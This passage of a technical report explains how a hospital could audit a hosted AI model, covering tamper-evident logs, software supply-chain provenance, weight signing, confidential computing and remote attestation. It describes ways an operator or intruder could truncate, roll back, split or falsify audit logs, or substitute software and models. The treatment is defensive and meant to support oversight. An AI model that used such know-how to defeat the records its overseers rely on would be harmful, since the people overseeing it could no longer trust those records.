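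The hospital wants to keep encrypted text for only 30 days, so the log has to allow for deletion. In *aiAuthZ*, the chain covers a hash of the content instead of the encrypted text. The operator can therefore delete the text from old rows, record the deletion, and still verify the chain.

### Attacks that remain

#### Cutting off the end

An intruder will most want to delete the latest entries, since those record the break-in. Ma and Tsudik call this truncation. In the gateway example, the intruder could delete entries 1,401 to 1,500 and leave a shorter log in which every tag is valid. The intruder can't write a new entry 1,401, because that would need a key the gateway has erased, so the log appears to stop at entry 1,400. On a gateway that handles 12 requests a second, somebody should notice this within a minute, but a log of administrator logins may often go hours without a new entry.

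Ma and Tsudik address this by folding each new signature into a single combined one and erasing the separate ones. The combined signature matches only the complete list, and nobody can subtract the last hundred entries from it. The hospital could more simply collect the latest hash and entry number every minute, which would limit an undetected cut to the last minute of entries.

#### Going back to an older state

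Backups weaken Ma and Tsudik's remedy. Suppose the hosting firm restores its log machine from last night's copy. The entries, keys and signatures are all genuine but old, and the log continues from there without today's entries. The hospital can detect this rollback by asking for a consistency proof from the last root it stored, because the firm can't produce one. A new auditor with no earlier root won't notice the rollback.

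A monotonic counter, a number in protected hardware that can go up but never down, helps detect rollbacks. The machine increases the counter and signs its value together with the root. After a rollback, the signed value is lower than the one in the hardware. Such counters are usually too slow to advance with every request, so the machine would advance the counter once per batch, and entries added since the last advance could still be rolled back undetected. The auditor also has to know which chip holds the counter, or the firm could switch to a machine with a new counter.

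Researchers have also put the log itself into protected hardware. *Right to History* (2026), which proposes verifiable records of AI agents' actions, cites an earlier system that kept append-only memory in such hardware, with an overhead of about 4 percent. That figure comes from a protocol in which several machines vote on a result, so it is weak evidence of the overhead for a busy log.

#### Showing different logs to different readers

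The hosting firm could keep two logs, one for the hospital and one for the auditor, and leave an embarrassing login out of the auditor's. Each log would have its own root, and every proof within it would be valid. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that such split views defeat the auditing their document describes, so users have to treat each log as a trusted third party.

The hospital and the auditor can catch the firm by comparing their roots for the same number of entries, if they think to do so and have a connection the firm doesn't control. Crosby and Wallach suggest that readers routinely share roots with one another, or that the log keeper publish them somewhere everyone looks, such as a newspaper.

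Independent witnesses make the comparison systematic. Each witness stores the last root it signed, and signs a new one only after checking a consistency proof between the two. Suppose there are five witnesses and readers accept only roots with four signatures. Any two groups of four share at least three members, so a split view would require three witnesses to sign both versions. Honest witnesses never do this, so two dishonest ones cannot create a split view. If readers accepted three signatures, a single dishonest witness could be enough. But requiring four signatures means readers get no new roots while two witnesses are offline. Witnesses see only hashes and no patient data, so the hospital could ask a university or another hospital to act as one.

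An outside timestamp is weaker than a witness. A timestamping authority signs a hash and the time, which prevents backdating by proving that the data existed by then. However, the authority will also sign the roots of two conflicting logs. *NovaFabric* (2026), a system for recording the runs of AI agents, combines such timestamps with a separate Merkle log for each customer. Separate logs suit confidential data, but each customer then has fewer other readers to compare roots with.

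Schneier and Kelsey proposed that machines also write one another's latest hashes into their own logs. At the hospital, the gateway and the inference server could do this every minute. An intruder who controlled only one of them then couldn't rewrite its log history unnoticed. The hosting firm controls both machines, so it could still rewrite both logs without being detected by this method.

#### Writing false entries

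The methods so far protect an entry only after somebody has written it. *Interesting bit of a quote* (Travis H., 2006) quotes a mailing-list warning from Kelsey that cryptographic logs only work if the machine is trustworthy when it writes the entry. If the hosting firm logs the hash of the agreed model while running a smaller one, the chain will preserve the false entry. To check for this, the auditor can compare the log with independent records and try repeating the recorded work.

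*ReplayAudit* (2026) tests auditing by repetition on fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. It seals the record of every training step, then an auditor reruns some of the steps and compares the results. In a 100-step test on a seven-billion-parameter model, the researchers planted two false measurements and one skipped update. An audit of ten randomly chosen steps rejected the record but didn't check the skipped update. A separate test aimed at that step caught it. If all steps are equally likely to be chosen, a ten-step audit has only a 10 percent chance of checking any particular false step. Such an audit would probably detect widespread falsification but can easily miss a few scattered false entries.

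### Uses for AI systems and their costs

Several recent systems apply these methods to AI, mostly to agents. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) records what an agent proposed to do, which rules and people approved it, and what then happened. It chains the records, builds Merkle trees, and writes the roots to a public blockchain, a shared record that many independent computers maintain. *AuditWeave* (2026) chains the steps of AI-assisted workflows. *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* (Jamshidi, Nafi and colleagues, 2026) covers tool calls. Before a model may use a tool, the system writes a manifest naming the tool, the permitted access and the time. It signs and verifies the manifest and adds it to a log.

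| System | Measured cost | Tested on |
|---|---|---|
| Bindschaedler and colleagues | 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, $2.30 per 100,000 events for the blockchain | Synthetic workloads, plus real records of a coding agent |
| *AuditWeave* | About 22 microseconds per event, 93 times as long as adding to a plain list | A benchmark suite |
| Jamshidi and colleagues | Up to 9.4 milliseconds to verify a manifest | Up to 50,000 synthetic manifests |

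None of these figures comes from a system in daily use, but they leave a wide margin for error. At 48 microseconds each, a million events a day would take 48 seconds of computing and add about half a gigabyte of storage. Even in 2009, Crosby and Wallach's prototype handled 1,750 events a second on one processor core, far more than the hospital's peak of 35 requests a second.

The blockchain would cost the hospital about $23 a day at the tested setting of one root per 100 events, or about $3.30 a day with one root a minute. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured the fees on a test network, so real prices may differ. They consider a public chain justified mainly when the parties haven't agreed on a neutral intermediary in advance. The hospital can name witnesses in its contract, so it probably doesn't need a blockchain. The researchers' system detected all the edits, deletions and reorderings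 they tried, but any correct hash chain should do that.

The manifest results deserve more caution. Verification succeeded only about 80 percent of the time at every workload size, and Jamshidi and colleagues attribute many of the failures to delays in reporting which signing keys were no longer valid. If those failures included legitimate requests, a hospital that blocked every failed check would lose many useful tool calls. The paper describes a Merkle tree, but one of its update formulas describes a plain chain, which wouldn't give the short proofs the paper claims. Its settings table still has placeholders where the signature scheme should be. The threat model also excludes insiders, whom the hospital has to consider.

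*AuditableLLM* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) records updates to the model itself in a hash chain and keeps the recording separate from the program that performs the updates. If the hosting firm fine-tuned the hospital's model every month, the chain would give the auditor an ordered history of the changes.

### Checking a claim that logs are "immutable"

Vendors often use the word for storage that refuses to overwrite files. Crosby and Wallach observe that the security of such "write only" products depends on their operating correctly, which a customer usually can't check. The hospital's auditor could ask the hosting firm these questions:

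- Who outside the firm receives the latest hash or root, and how often? If nobody does, the firm can rewrite the whole log.
- Can the auditor pick any request and get an inclusion proof, then check it with software that the firm didn't write?
- Can the firm prove that today's log extends a root the hospital stored last month?
- What happens to the log and its keys when the firm restores a machine from a backup? A good answer names a counter or an outside party that would expose the rollback.
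- How do the hospital and the auditor know that they see the same log? "Both can verify it" isn't an answer, because both versions of a split log would pass.
- How long does an entry wait before the log covers it, and who can edit it in the meantime?
- Who holds the signing keys, and can one administrator use them alone?
- How does the firm delete text that it may no longer keep, and does the log still verify afterwards?
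- Will the firm allow a test on a copy? The auditor would alter one entry, delete another, cut off the last hundred and restore yesterday's backup, and the firm's own checks should detect all four.

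## Tying the deployed software to source code that others can review

Each of the hospital's log entries includes a hash of the vLLM image and its settings. Witnesses and consistency proofs prevent the hosting firm from changing that hash later. But the hash identifies only the binary, the compiled program that the machine runs. Suppose the firm adds six lines to vLLM that copy psychiatric notes to another machine, compiles the result and logs its hash. Every log entry would be true and every check would succeed. Nobody can recover the source code from the hash, or tell from it whether anyone outside the firm has read that code. So the hospital also needs evidence for each step between the source code and the release.

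### From source code to a public release

vLLM depends on PyTorch and many other packages, and an instruction to install the latest version of each can give a different result every day. Developers prevent this by pinning their dependencies. A pin by version number rules out surprise upgrades, and a pin by hash also rules out a different file under the same number. Neither helps if the file was already malicious when the developers pinned it.

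A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the components in a finished program, with their versions and often their hashes. When somebody reports a dangerous version of a package, the hosting firm can search its SBOMs in seconds instead of opening every image, but an SBOM doesn't rule anything out by itself. It can miss code that developers copied from another project, because the copy has no version number. The unsafe socket code that Oligo found in several inference servers spread through such copying.

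Build provenance is a statement that a build service took a particular version of the source, ran certain steps and produced a binary with a certain hash. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an open industry framework, grades builds by how hard their provenance is to fake.

| Build level | Requirement | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Nothing |
| 1 | Provenance exists | Honest mistakes, such as building from the wrong version |
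| 2 | A hosted build service makes and signs the provenance | Changes to the binary after the build |
| 3 | The service also isolates builds and keeps its signing key away from their steps | Interference between builds, and forged provenance from the project's own staff |

At level 3, the hosting firm could no longer compile its six extra lines and present the result as the public version of vLLM. It could still put those lines in its own repository and get valid provenance for them, but the provenance would identify that repository to an auditor. SLSA has separate levels for handling source code, and the highest requires a second person to review each change.

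Provenance still depends on trusting the build service. A reproducible build removes that dependence, because anyone who starts from the same source and tools gets the identical binary. If the auditor and a university each rebuild the image and get the logged hash, an attacker could have tampered with the image only by corrupting all three builds in the same way, for example through a malicious compiler that all three used.

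The developer then signs the release, so nobody without the signing key can issue one. But whoever holds the key can sign two builds, one for the public and one for the hospital. A public release log, which is a transparency log with an entry for every release, keeps the second build from being hidden. The hospital's software sends notes only to servers whose software is in the log, so the firm would have to list its special build there to use it.

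This works only if everyone sees the same log, so outside witnesses countersign it. transparency.dev's *Hardening Witnesses with Confidential Computing* points out that witnesses keep no history of what they have signed, which makes misuse of a stolen witness key much harder to detect than misuse of the log's own key.

### The LiteLLM packages of March 2026

LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that passes requests to many model providers, and it usually holds the API keys for all of them. On 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded two malicious versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, to PyPI, the public registry of Python packages. The added code collected passwords, cloud keys and other secrets and sent them to the attackers. In 1.82.8, it ran whenever Python started, even if no program used LiteLLM. PyPI blocked both versions within hours. The maintainers traced the theft of their upload credentials to a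 compromised version of Trivy, a security scanner they ran in their build process.

Neither package matched a release in the project's public repository. Signed provenance would have exposed the mismatch automatically if the project had issued it for every release and installers had required it. A thief with only the upload credentials could not have produced a valid statement linking the new files to LiteLLM's source. If the thieves had altered the repository and an uncompromised build service had built the package from it, the provenance would have been valid but would have identified the altered source. If they had controlled the build service, they could have signed a false statement naming the genuine source. A reproducible build could still have exposed them, because a package rebuilt from that source would not have matched theirs.

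Pinning dependencies would have protected users without disclosing anything. The maintainers say the official LiteLLM container was unaffected because it pinned its dependencies. After the attack, a software bill of materials (SBOM) would have shown a hosting firm which of its images contained the bad versions and therefore which keys to replace.

### Signing the weights

Nobody can review weights line by line, so the hospital needs to know who published them and whether anyone has altered them since. In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of a tool for signing models. It hashes every file in the model's folder, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest. A valid signature rules out changes after signing, but it doesn't show how the developer trained the model.

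A badly designed hash can match even though the model behaves differently. Suppose the hash covers only the model's numbers, in order. A table with the rows 1 2 3 and 4 5 6 gives the same sequence as a table with the rows 1 2, 3 4 and 5 6, but the two tables behave differently in a calculation. The hash therefore also has to cover the name, shape and number format of each table.

A check of the deployed model also has to cover the small files stored beside the weights. For example, the chat template sets the text around each request, and an operator could use it to add a hidden instruction to every prompt without changing the weights. A hash of the main weights file would also miss an adapter, which is a small set of extra weights that the server applies on top of the main ones.

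An honest change can also stop the weights from matching the developer's hash, as when the hosting firm converts them from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers to save memory. The firm should then give the auditor the conversion program and its settings, so that the auditor can repeat the conversion and compare the results.

The hash should also cover the copy of the weights that the server loads. Tinfoil's server loads the weights after start-up, so the processor's start-up measurement doesn't include them. Tinfoil packages them as a read-only disk volume, and a part of the Linux kernel called dm-verity checks each block against a Merkle root as the server reads it. The root is in a configuration file, and the hash of that file is in the kernel's start-up settings, which the processor measures. If the measured software loads weights only from this volume, an operator can't hash the genuine file and then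 load a smaller model. Dm-verity checks only reads from disk, so it wouldn't detect a later change in the GPU's memory.

### Why GPU serving images are hard to reproduce

Two builds of the same program often differ for trivial reasons, such as the compiler writing the date into the binary or the packaging tool storing files in a different order. Developers know how to fix these differences, but GPU software adds harder problems. A vLLM image includes NVIDIA libraries that outsiders get only as binaries, so an auditor can check their hashes but can't rebuild them. Compiling the GPU routines for several generations of chip can take hours. Some code doesn't exist until the server starts, because PyTorch can compile routines on the machine. It may time several versions and keep the fastest, so two identical machines can run different code.

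Apple and Meta handle code generated at run time differently. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* rules out creating new code on its Apple-chip servers while they run. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025) lists the cache of runtime GPU routines as a separate category in its release log, alongside containers and models.

If nobody can reproduce the whole image, the operator can fall back on a trusted build service. Tinfoil (2025) described using GitHub, which hosts its source code, for this. GitHub's machines compiled the program, and GitHub's build worker signed a log entry naming the repository, source version and build tools. Customers had to trust GitHub to compile the code honestly, and Tinfoil said it was working on reproducible builds so that they wouldn't have to. Tinfoil now describes the image of its confidential virtual machine as reproducible byte for byte. That image doesn't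 include the model weights, and the configuration file lists the containers separately.

A build service works well against the hospital's main worry, a dishonest hosting firm. GitHub has little reason to help the firm cheat one customer, and checking its signature takes a moment instead of hours of compiling. A build service is weaker against an attacker who breaks into it, because every customer relies on the same one. With a reproducible build, one honest person can expose the fraud by rebuilding the image. The hospital could ask for a build service for the whole image and reproducible builds for the parts that allow them.

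### Apple Private Cloud Compute

Apple announced Private Cloud Compute (PCC) in 2024 to handle requests that need a larger model than a phone, tablet or laptop can run. The servers use Apple's own chips and a cut-down version of its operating systems that has no remote shell.

For each production release, Apple records the measurements of all the code in an append-only public log. It promises to publish the complete software image within 90 days of the log entry, or earlier if the relevant updates are already out. The images include the bootloader and the security processor's firmware, both unencrypted. Before a phone sends anything, it checks the server's signed hardware report. It encrypts the request's key only for servers whose measurements match a release in the log, so a server running an unlisted build can't read the request.

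If the hosting firm followed the same 90-day limit, the hospital could send 90 million requests to a release before any outsider could inspect it.

Apple also tries to prevent anyone who has compromised a server from steering a chosen person's requests to it. A relay run by another company hides the phone's internet address, and a single-use credential shows that the request is valid without identifying the user. The phone encrypts each request for only some of the servers, which a load balancer proposes without information that identifies the user. An attacker with one compromised server would therefore get a small share of everybody's traffic instead of the chosen person's requests.

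#### The research environment

Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools that run on an Apple-silicon Mac with at least 16 gigabytes of memory. Researchers can use them to list the releases, check the log's consistency and download the binaries. They can also start a release in a virtual machine, send requests to a demonstration model, and modify and debug the software. Most of the software runs exactly as it does on a real server, but Apple had to adapt the start-up process and the kernel for the virtual machine.

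Apple has published source code for four projects, under a licence that limits its use. One creates and checks the hardware reports, another filters the logs that leave a server, and a third includes the program on the user's device that refuses unlisted software. The third is especially useful because Apple writes the software on both the device and the server. The fourth contains the research tools.

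Apple offers up to $1 million for reporting a flaw, and up to $100,000 for a way to run code that the hardware report doesn't cover. Apple has also commissioned an independent examination of its controls over the system that provisions the servers.

#### The extension to Google Cloud

In June 2026, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that some requests would go to Google's data centres, where the servers use NVIDIA GPUs and Intel processors. In its own supply chain, Apple photographs server components at high resolution before sealing each machine, and an outside observer monitors the checks when the machines arrive. For Google's machines, Apple keeps an append-only ledger of all the hardware in the Private Cloud Compute fleet. Anyone who added a tampered server would have to either leave it out of the ledger or create an entry that nobody could remove without detection.

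The second new measure covers components that could leak users' data if compromised. Evidence about their software must rest on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors, so an attacker who stole one vendor's signing key could forge only part of the evidence. The measure would not detect a fault in the software itself, because both vendors' chips would correctly report the faulty version.

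Apple includes everything from the firmware and the host operating system to the application in the trusted computing base, instead of relying on encrypted memory to keep the host out. It promises to publish all the binaries and give researchers access to live servers in a research mode. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, say that Google and Apple developed an open-source host stack so that outsiders can inspect that layer too. The protections were incomplete when announced, and Apple planned to phase them in during a summer preview.

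flyingpenguin's blog post *Apple WWDC Announces Privacy Leap Off a Cliff* objects that Apple offers no reproducible build, so nobody outside the company can confirm that the servers run the published source. This seriously limits what the source code can prove. However, Apple's devices check the measurements of the binaries, and researchers can download and inspect those same binaries, though this takes longer because machine code is much harder to read than source.

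### What Apple, Meta, Google and Tinfoil publish

Meta's service handles WhatsApp messages, for example to summarise unread ones. Cloudflare keeps the service's release log, so Meta can't rewrite it alone. But Meta states that this is a simple log, not a Merkle tree, so users must trust Cloudflare more than they would if the log provided short consistency proofs. Meta keeps the models and system prompts private but logs their hashes, so an outsider can learn that a prompt has changed but not what it now contains.

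Meta's log entries also expire, after weeks for the base image and months for models. Without expiry dates, the log would still list old releases with known flaws, and an operator could keep running them. Meta can withdraw a release sooner through a revocation list. It publishes a new list every three hours, but each list's signature is valid for 24 hours, so someone who withheld the newest list could keep a withdrawn release in use for about a day.

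Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a service that handles requests from Google's own products, such as Pixel phones. Google publishes the hashes of its server programs in a ledger before those programs handle any traffic. It shows binaries and source code to outside auditors, but it checks its servers against internal reference values, the measurements it expects from an approved machine. An outsider can therefore see a published hash but cannot confirm that a particular server runs that program. Google planned to let experts inspect this evidence in later releases.

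The table follows each company's own account, except for Apple's build recipe, where it follows flyingpenguin.

| | Apple | Meta | Google | Tinfoil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Selected parts, under a limited licence | Not among the items it logs | For auditors | All security-critical parts |
| Binaries | Every production image, within 90 days | For eligible researchers | For auditors | Virtual-machine image that anyone can rebuild |
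| Hashes | All code, in a public log | Code, models and prompts, in Cloudflare's log | Server programs, in a public ledger | Firmware, image, weights and settings |
| Build recipe | None that outsiders can use to reproduce a release | Not among the items it logs | Internal, with controls that Google likens to SLSA's | Public for the virtual-machine image |
| Reference values | Public measurements in the log | Logged hashes, plus minimum firmware versions in the app | Internal | Public, in a signed log entry |

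Of the four, Tinfoil lets an outsider check the most steps between source code and server without permission. Apple publishes less source code, but its research environment allows experiments that reading code can't replace. Meta's and Google's designs depend more on people the companies choose to give access. The hospital's auditor could ask the hosting firm to fill in the same five rows, and treat every "internal" entry as a claim the hospital can't check for itself.

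### Whether anyone has read the code

A release log deters an operator from making a secret build for one target, because the build needs a public entry before clients will accept it. But the log doesn't require anyone to read the code behind the entry. Tinfoil's router, the program that passes requests on to the models, looks up the latest release in a model's repository and accepts servers that match it. If Tinfoil openly published a harmful release, the router would immediately accept servers running it, and customers would have no protection until somebody noticed the change.

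There is some evidence that outside reviewers do read the source code. For NCC Group's *Public Report Google Private AI Compute Review*, ten consultants spent 100 person-days on Google's service, including a source review of the server that receives users' requests. At 200 lines an hour and eight hours a day, that is enough time to read at most 160,000 lines, and the consultants also had to examine the architecture and the cryptography. The service has kept changing since then. The 2025 design discarded users' data at the end of a session, but *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports plans for memory on Google's servers, which will need a separate review.

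At least one outside researcher has also examined Apple's published code closely. In July 2026, Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) described a flaw that its researcher Drinor Selmanaj had found using Apple's research environment. An attacker with access to a server's set-up could write files with full administrator rights during start-up. In the published source, a function that should have checked part of that set-up was empty. According to TheSpaceLab's *Apple Private Cloud Compute Flaw Let a Researcher Write Files as Root* (2026), Apple fixed the flaw and paid $150,000, and the research reported no compromise of a real server. Publishing the software made this discovery possible, but the faulty release had already passed Apple's process, and its log entry would have looked like any other.

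In addition to requiring a log entry, the hospital could set its software to accept only releases that carry a second signature, from an auditor who states which changes they have read. This would slow urgent fixes and cost money. If the hosting firm installed a new vLLM release every two weeks and the auditor needed three days for each, the hospital would pay for 78 days of reading a year.

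## Proving remotely what a server is running

A release log lets the hospital identify the software it is willing to use, but doesn't show whether the hosting firm's machine has loaded it. Remote attestation can show this, because the processor records what the machine loads and signs the record with a key that the firm doesn't control.

### Measured boot

In a measured boot, each program in the start-up chain hashes the next one before running it, and adds the hash to a register in protected hardware. Software can't write a value of its own choice into the register. It can only extend the existing value:

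new = H(old ‖ H(component))

The register starts at zero and resets only when the machine restarts. Tampering with the kernel is detectable because the firmware hashes the kernel before it runs, and the kernel can't later remove that hash.

The toy hash from the log example (multiply by 37, add, keep the last three digits) works here too. Suppose the three components have the hashes 412, 207 and 655.

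| Component | Its hash | Calculation | Register |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware | 412 | 0 × 37 + 412 = 412 | 412 |
| Kernel and its settings | 207 | 412 × 37 + 207 = 15,451 | 451 |
| Inference server and its settings | 655 | 451 × 37 + 655 = 17,342 | 342 |

An administrator now changes one kernel setting to allow remote logins. The kernel's code is the same, but the hash of the kernel and its settings changes from 207 to 931. The register reads 175 after the kernel and 130 at the end, so the hospital, which expects 342, can tell that something changed. To find out what, it can ask for the list of component hashes and repeat the calculation. The firm can't falsify that list, because a false list wouldn't produce the signed value.

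Real machines use SHA-256 or a longer hash, and usually several registers. They may also use Secure Boot, which blocks software without a valid signature. Measured boot doesn't block anything, so it helps only if somebody compares the result with an expected value.

The chain of measurements begins with a root of trust in the processor, which nothing else measures. An ordinary chain ends at the operating system, so it doesn't cover vLLM. A small boot program inside the approved image therefore has to hash vLLM and its settings and extend the register with the result before launching vLLM.

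### Keeping the host out of memory

The record would be of little use if the cloud company could read the notes or alter vLLM in memory afterwards. In a confidential virtual machine (CVM), the processor encrypts data on its way to the memory chips and decrypts it on the way back, using keys that no software can read. The hypervisor still allocates memory and carries disk and network traffic, but it can read only encrypted data in the CVM's private memory. It can still observe the pattern of memory accesses, as Gloria Z notes.

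AMD's version is SEV-SNP and Intel's is TDX. On AMD chips, a separate security processor manages the keys and measures the CVM's initial memory. On Intel chips, a small Intel-signed program called the TDX module sits between the hypervisor and the CVM. TDX gives the CVM four registers that it can extend during start-up.

The host creates the CVM, so it could start one with different software. *PAL*M* (2026), a system for attesting properties of AI models, therefore doesn't trust a CVM until it has produced a valid report. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) notes that disks need separate protection and that TDX users have to set up the encryption themselves.

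### Extending the protection to the GPUs

The CPU's memory encryption doesn't cover the GPUs. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two ways to include them. An operator can attach an ordinary accelerator to the CVM, but they warn that this approach isn't airtight, and the data travels to the accelerator unencrypted. The operator can instead use an accelerator with its own trusted execution environment, such as NVIDIA's H100 or its successors. vLLM handles the text on the CPU before the GPU processes it, so the hospital needs protection on both and an encrypted link between them.

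An H100 in confidential mode measures its own firmware and signs a report with a key that traces back to NVIDIA. The report covers the firmware and whether confidential mode is on. The host chooses which device to attach, so the software in the CVM has to check this report before it uses the GPU. The CVM's driver and the GPU then agree on session keys. The GPU can't read the CVM's private memory directly, so the driver encrypts each piece of data and places it in a shared buffer, where the host can see it only in encrypted form. The GPU then fetches the data and decrypts it.

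Sources disagree about whether the GPU's memory is encrypted. *C8s* (2026), which describes a confidential version of Kubernetes, reports that the encryption extends to it. Chrapek and colleagues report that the H100's memory is unencrypted, and *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) describes access controls instead of encryption on the newer B300. The difference matters mainly if somebody can physically probe the chip.

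The hospital's model also needs two GPUs per copy. The direct links between H100s are unencrypted, but Blackwell GPUs, including the B200 and B300, can encrypt the links between them. On the B300, a host program called Fabric Manager controls which GPUs can exchange data. Yin and Wang point out that customers can't yet attest this program or the routes it sets up.

### The exchange

*EnclaveX* (2026), another confidential AI system, adopts the standard terms for the roles involved. The attester is the machine that produces the evidence, the verifier checks that evidence, and the relying party decides whether to trust the machine. The hospital can run its own verifier or use somebody else's, as *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) does by sending reports to an Intel service. The hosting firm shouldn't run the verifier, because it would then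 be vouching for itself again.

1. The hospital's verifier sends a fresh random number.
2. The software in the CVM obtains a report from each GPU that includes this number. It then hashes the number, its own public key and the GPU reports together, and gives the result to the CPU. AMD's and Intel's reports both reserve 64 bytes for such data.
3. The CPU signs a report containing those bytes, the CVM's measurements, the versions of its own firmware and whether debugging is on.
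4. The verifier checks the signature and follows the certificates from the chip's key to the manufacturer's root certificate. It does the same for the GPUs, up to NVIDIA's root.
5. It compares the firmware versions with the oldest it accepts, and the measurements with those of the approved release.
6. It recomputes the hash from step 2 and confirms that the public key belongs to the connection it is using.

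The random number prevents the firm from reusing a good report after loading other software. Including the GPU reports in the CPU's report prevents the firm from pairing a CVM running the expected software with reports from GPUs in another machine, provided the measured software collected those reports from the GPUs it uses.

The firmware check detects processors with known flaws, which an attacker may have used to get into the CVM. Such a processor can still produce a valid signature over the correct measurements.

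### Binding the report to the connection

Suppose an attacker has stolen the private key behind the hosting firm's website certificate and can redirect the hospital's traffic. The attacker's machine accepts the connection with the stolen key, passes the random number to the genuine server and sends back the genuine report. The certificate and the report are both valid, but they belong to different machines. If the hospital skips step 6, the attacker can read the notes, forward them to the real server and return a correct summary. Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines*, call this an endpoint-substitution relay. (TLS is the protocol that encrypts ordinary web connections.)

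An early remedy, from *Integrating Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security* (2018), puts the attestation evidence in the server's certificate. The protected software generates the private key, and the evidence identifies the matching public key. A relay without the private key can't complete the connection. However, the key may stay in use for months, and anyone who copies it once can set up a relay and, if necessary, obtain fresh evidence for that key from the genuine server.

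Gu and colleagues instead attest the temporary key that the server creates for each connection. Their program, TLSLatch, holds back the client's data until the check succeeds, then lets the normal connection continue. An attacker with a stolen long-term key would also need the temporary key, which never leaves the CVM. Small requests took 57 to 66 percent less time with TLSLatch than with a method that wraps one encrypted connection inside another. The researchers tested servers with Hygon's CVM technology, so the time saved may differ on AMD and Intel.

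Binding also requires a change to the hospital's gateway, which currently decrypts every request outside any protected area. The firm could let encrypted traffic pass through to the CVM. Or the hospital could encrypt the notes a second time with the CVM's key, so that the gateway decrypts only the outer layer. Either way, the gateway can no longer read the prompt to choose a server.

### Releasing weights and patient notes

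A model owner with secret weights also needs to check what a server is running before letting it decrypt them. In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's reference design, the service provider stores only encrypted weights, and a separate key service holds the decryption key. The protected program copies in the encrypted weights, opens an encrypted connection to the key service and sends it a signed report containing a new public key. The key service verifies the report, encrypts the decryption key with that public key and sends it back. Only the program that holds the matching private key can then decrypt the weights.

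The location of the key service determines who could bypass this check:

- In the cloud provider's own key service, set-up is easy, but an attacker who takes over the model owner's administrator account can edit the access rules and decrypt the weights. The cloud provider could bypass the rules too.
- On a machine the model owner controls, that risk goes away, but the owner has to protect the keys and write the verification code correctly.
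- Inside the protected area, the key never leaves it. This suits the most dangerous models, but the service needs somewhere to keep the key when the machine restarts.

Old software is a risk in all three. If the key service still accepts a release with a known flaw, an attacker can start that release, get the key and use the flaw to extract the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore want the key service to stop accepting withdrawn releases, and they warn against giving keys to a program in debug mode, because an outsider can inspect it. They also suggest keeping the service offline except when a server needs to load the weights.

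The hospital's weights are public, so here the notes need protecting. In the paper's simplest method for protecting user data, the client itself checks the report and encrypts the data with the public key in it. Whoever releases the secret has to wait for the check to finish, because a failed result would come too late to protect the notes if the server already had them.

### What a valid report proves

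If all the checks pass, the hospital knows that a genuine chip with acceptable firmware started a CVM with the expected measurements. It also knows that the measured software put this connection's key into a report made after the hospital's request. These facts support the audit's four claims to different degrees.

| Claim | What the report adds | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Software | The machine started the approved image with the measured settings | Changes after start-up, and settings left out of the measurement |
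| Separation | The CVM's protection against the host is on | Mix-ups between patients inside vLLM |
| Record | The approved logging program started | Lost entries, and other machines that also handle requests |
| Model | The approved loader started, and it may check the weights against a hash | Whether the loader works correctly, and which model produced a given answer |

A report can be valid even after an intruder has taken over vLLM through a bug, because the registers still contain the values from start-up. It is also valid if the approved code itself leaks notes.

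The report also doesn't establish who owns the machine or where it is, and somebody with physical access may be able to defeat the protection. The report doesn't guarantee that the CVM will keep running, since the host can switch it off at any moment, and *PAL*M* explicitly leaves such attacks out of scope. Anyone who can misuse the chip maker's signing keys could produce a valid report without a genuine chip.

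### What the protection costs in speed

Four studies measured the performance overhead of protection by running the same model with and without it. Chrapek and colleagues at ETH Zurich had support from Intel. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* is by Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), who work for Anonym, Mozilla's advertising company. The other two studies come from confidential computing vendors. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* is by Asad and Grunseid (2026), who work for Confidential.ai, and the other is by Yin and Wang, who work for Phala.

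| Measured by | Hardware | Model and software | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | One H100, AMD processor | Llama2 7B, vLLM | 4 to 8% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100, Intel TDX | Mistral-7B, server not named | 15.0% (published as 17.7%) |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100, Intel TDX | Qwen3-30B-A3B, server not named | 17.5% (published as 21.1%) |
| Yin and Wang | B300, Intel TDX | Several models, vLLM with default scheduling | 13 to 27% |
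| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, Intel TDX | Qwen3-8B, SGLang as shipped | 34 to 39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Four B200s, Intel TDX | MiniMax-M2.7, patched SGLang | 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, Intel TDX | MiniMax-M2.7, patched SGLang | About 3% |

Wang and colleagues published larger figures because they divided the loss by the speed with protection on, not by the original speed. Mistral-7B slowed from 1,458.65 to 1,239.26 tokens a second, a loss of 15.0 percent of its original speed. The published figure of 17.7 percent is still useful because it is the extra capacity needed to make up the loss.

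Their tests sent 10 requests a second to Mistral-7B and 5 to Qwen3. In a separate test, the unprotected server completed only about 1.5 requests a second with Mistral-7B and 1.0 with Qwen3. If requests in the two tests were similar in length, the server was overloaded both with and without protection, so the published delays are mostly time spent queueing. The tests also ran without Secure Boot.

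#### Why the results differ so much

Confidential mode barely slows the GPU's arithmetic. Yin and Wang ran a large matrix multiplication on a B300 in this mode at 99.8 percent of the normal speed. Most of the slowdown comes from communication with the CPU, which the inference server needs for every token.

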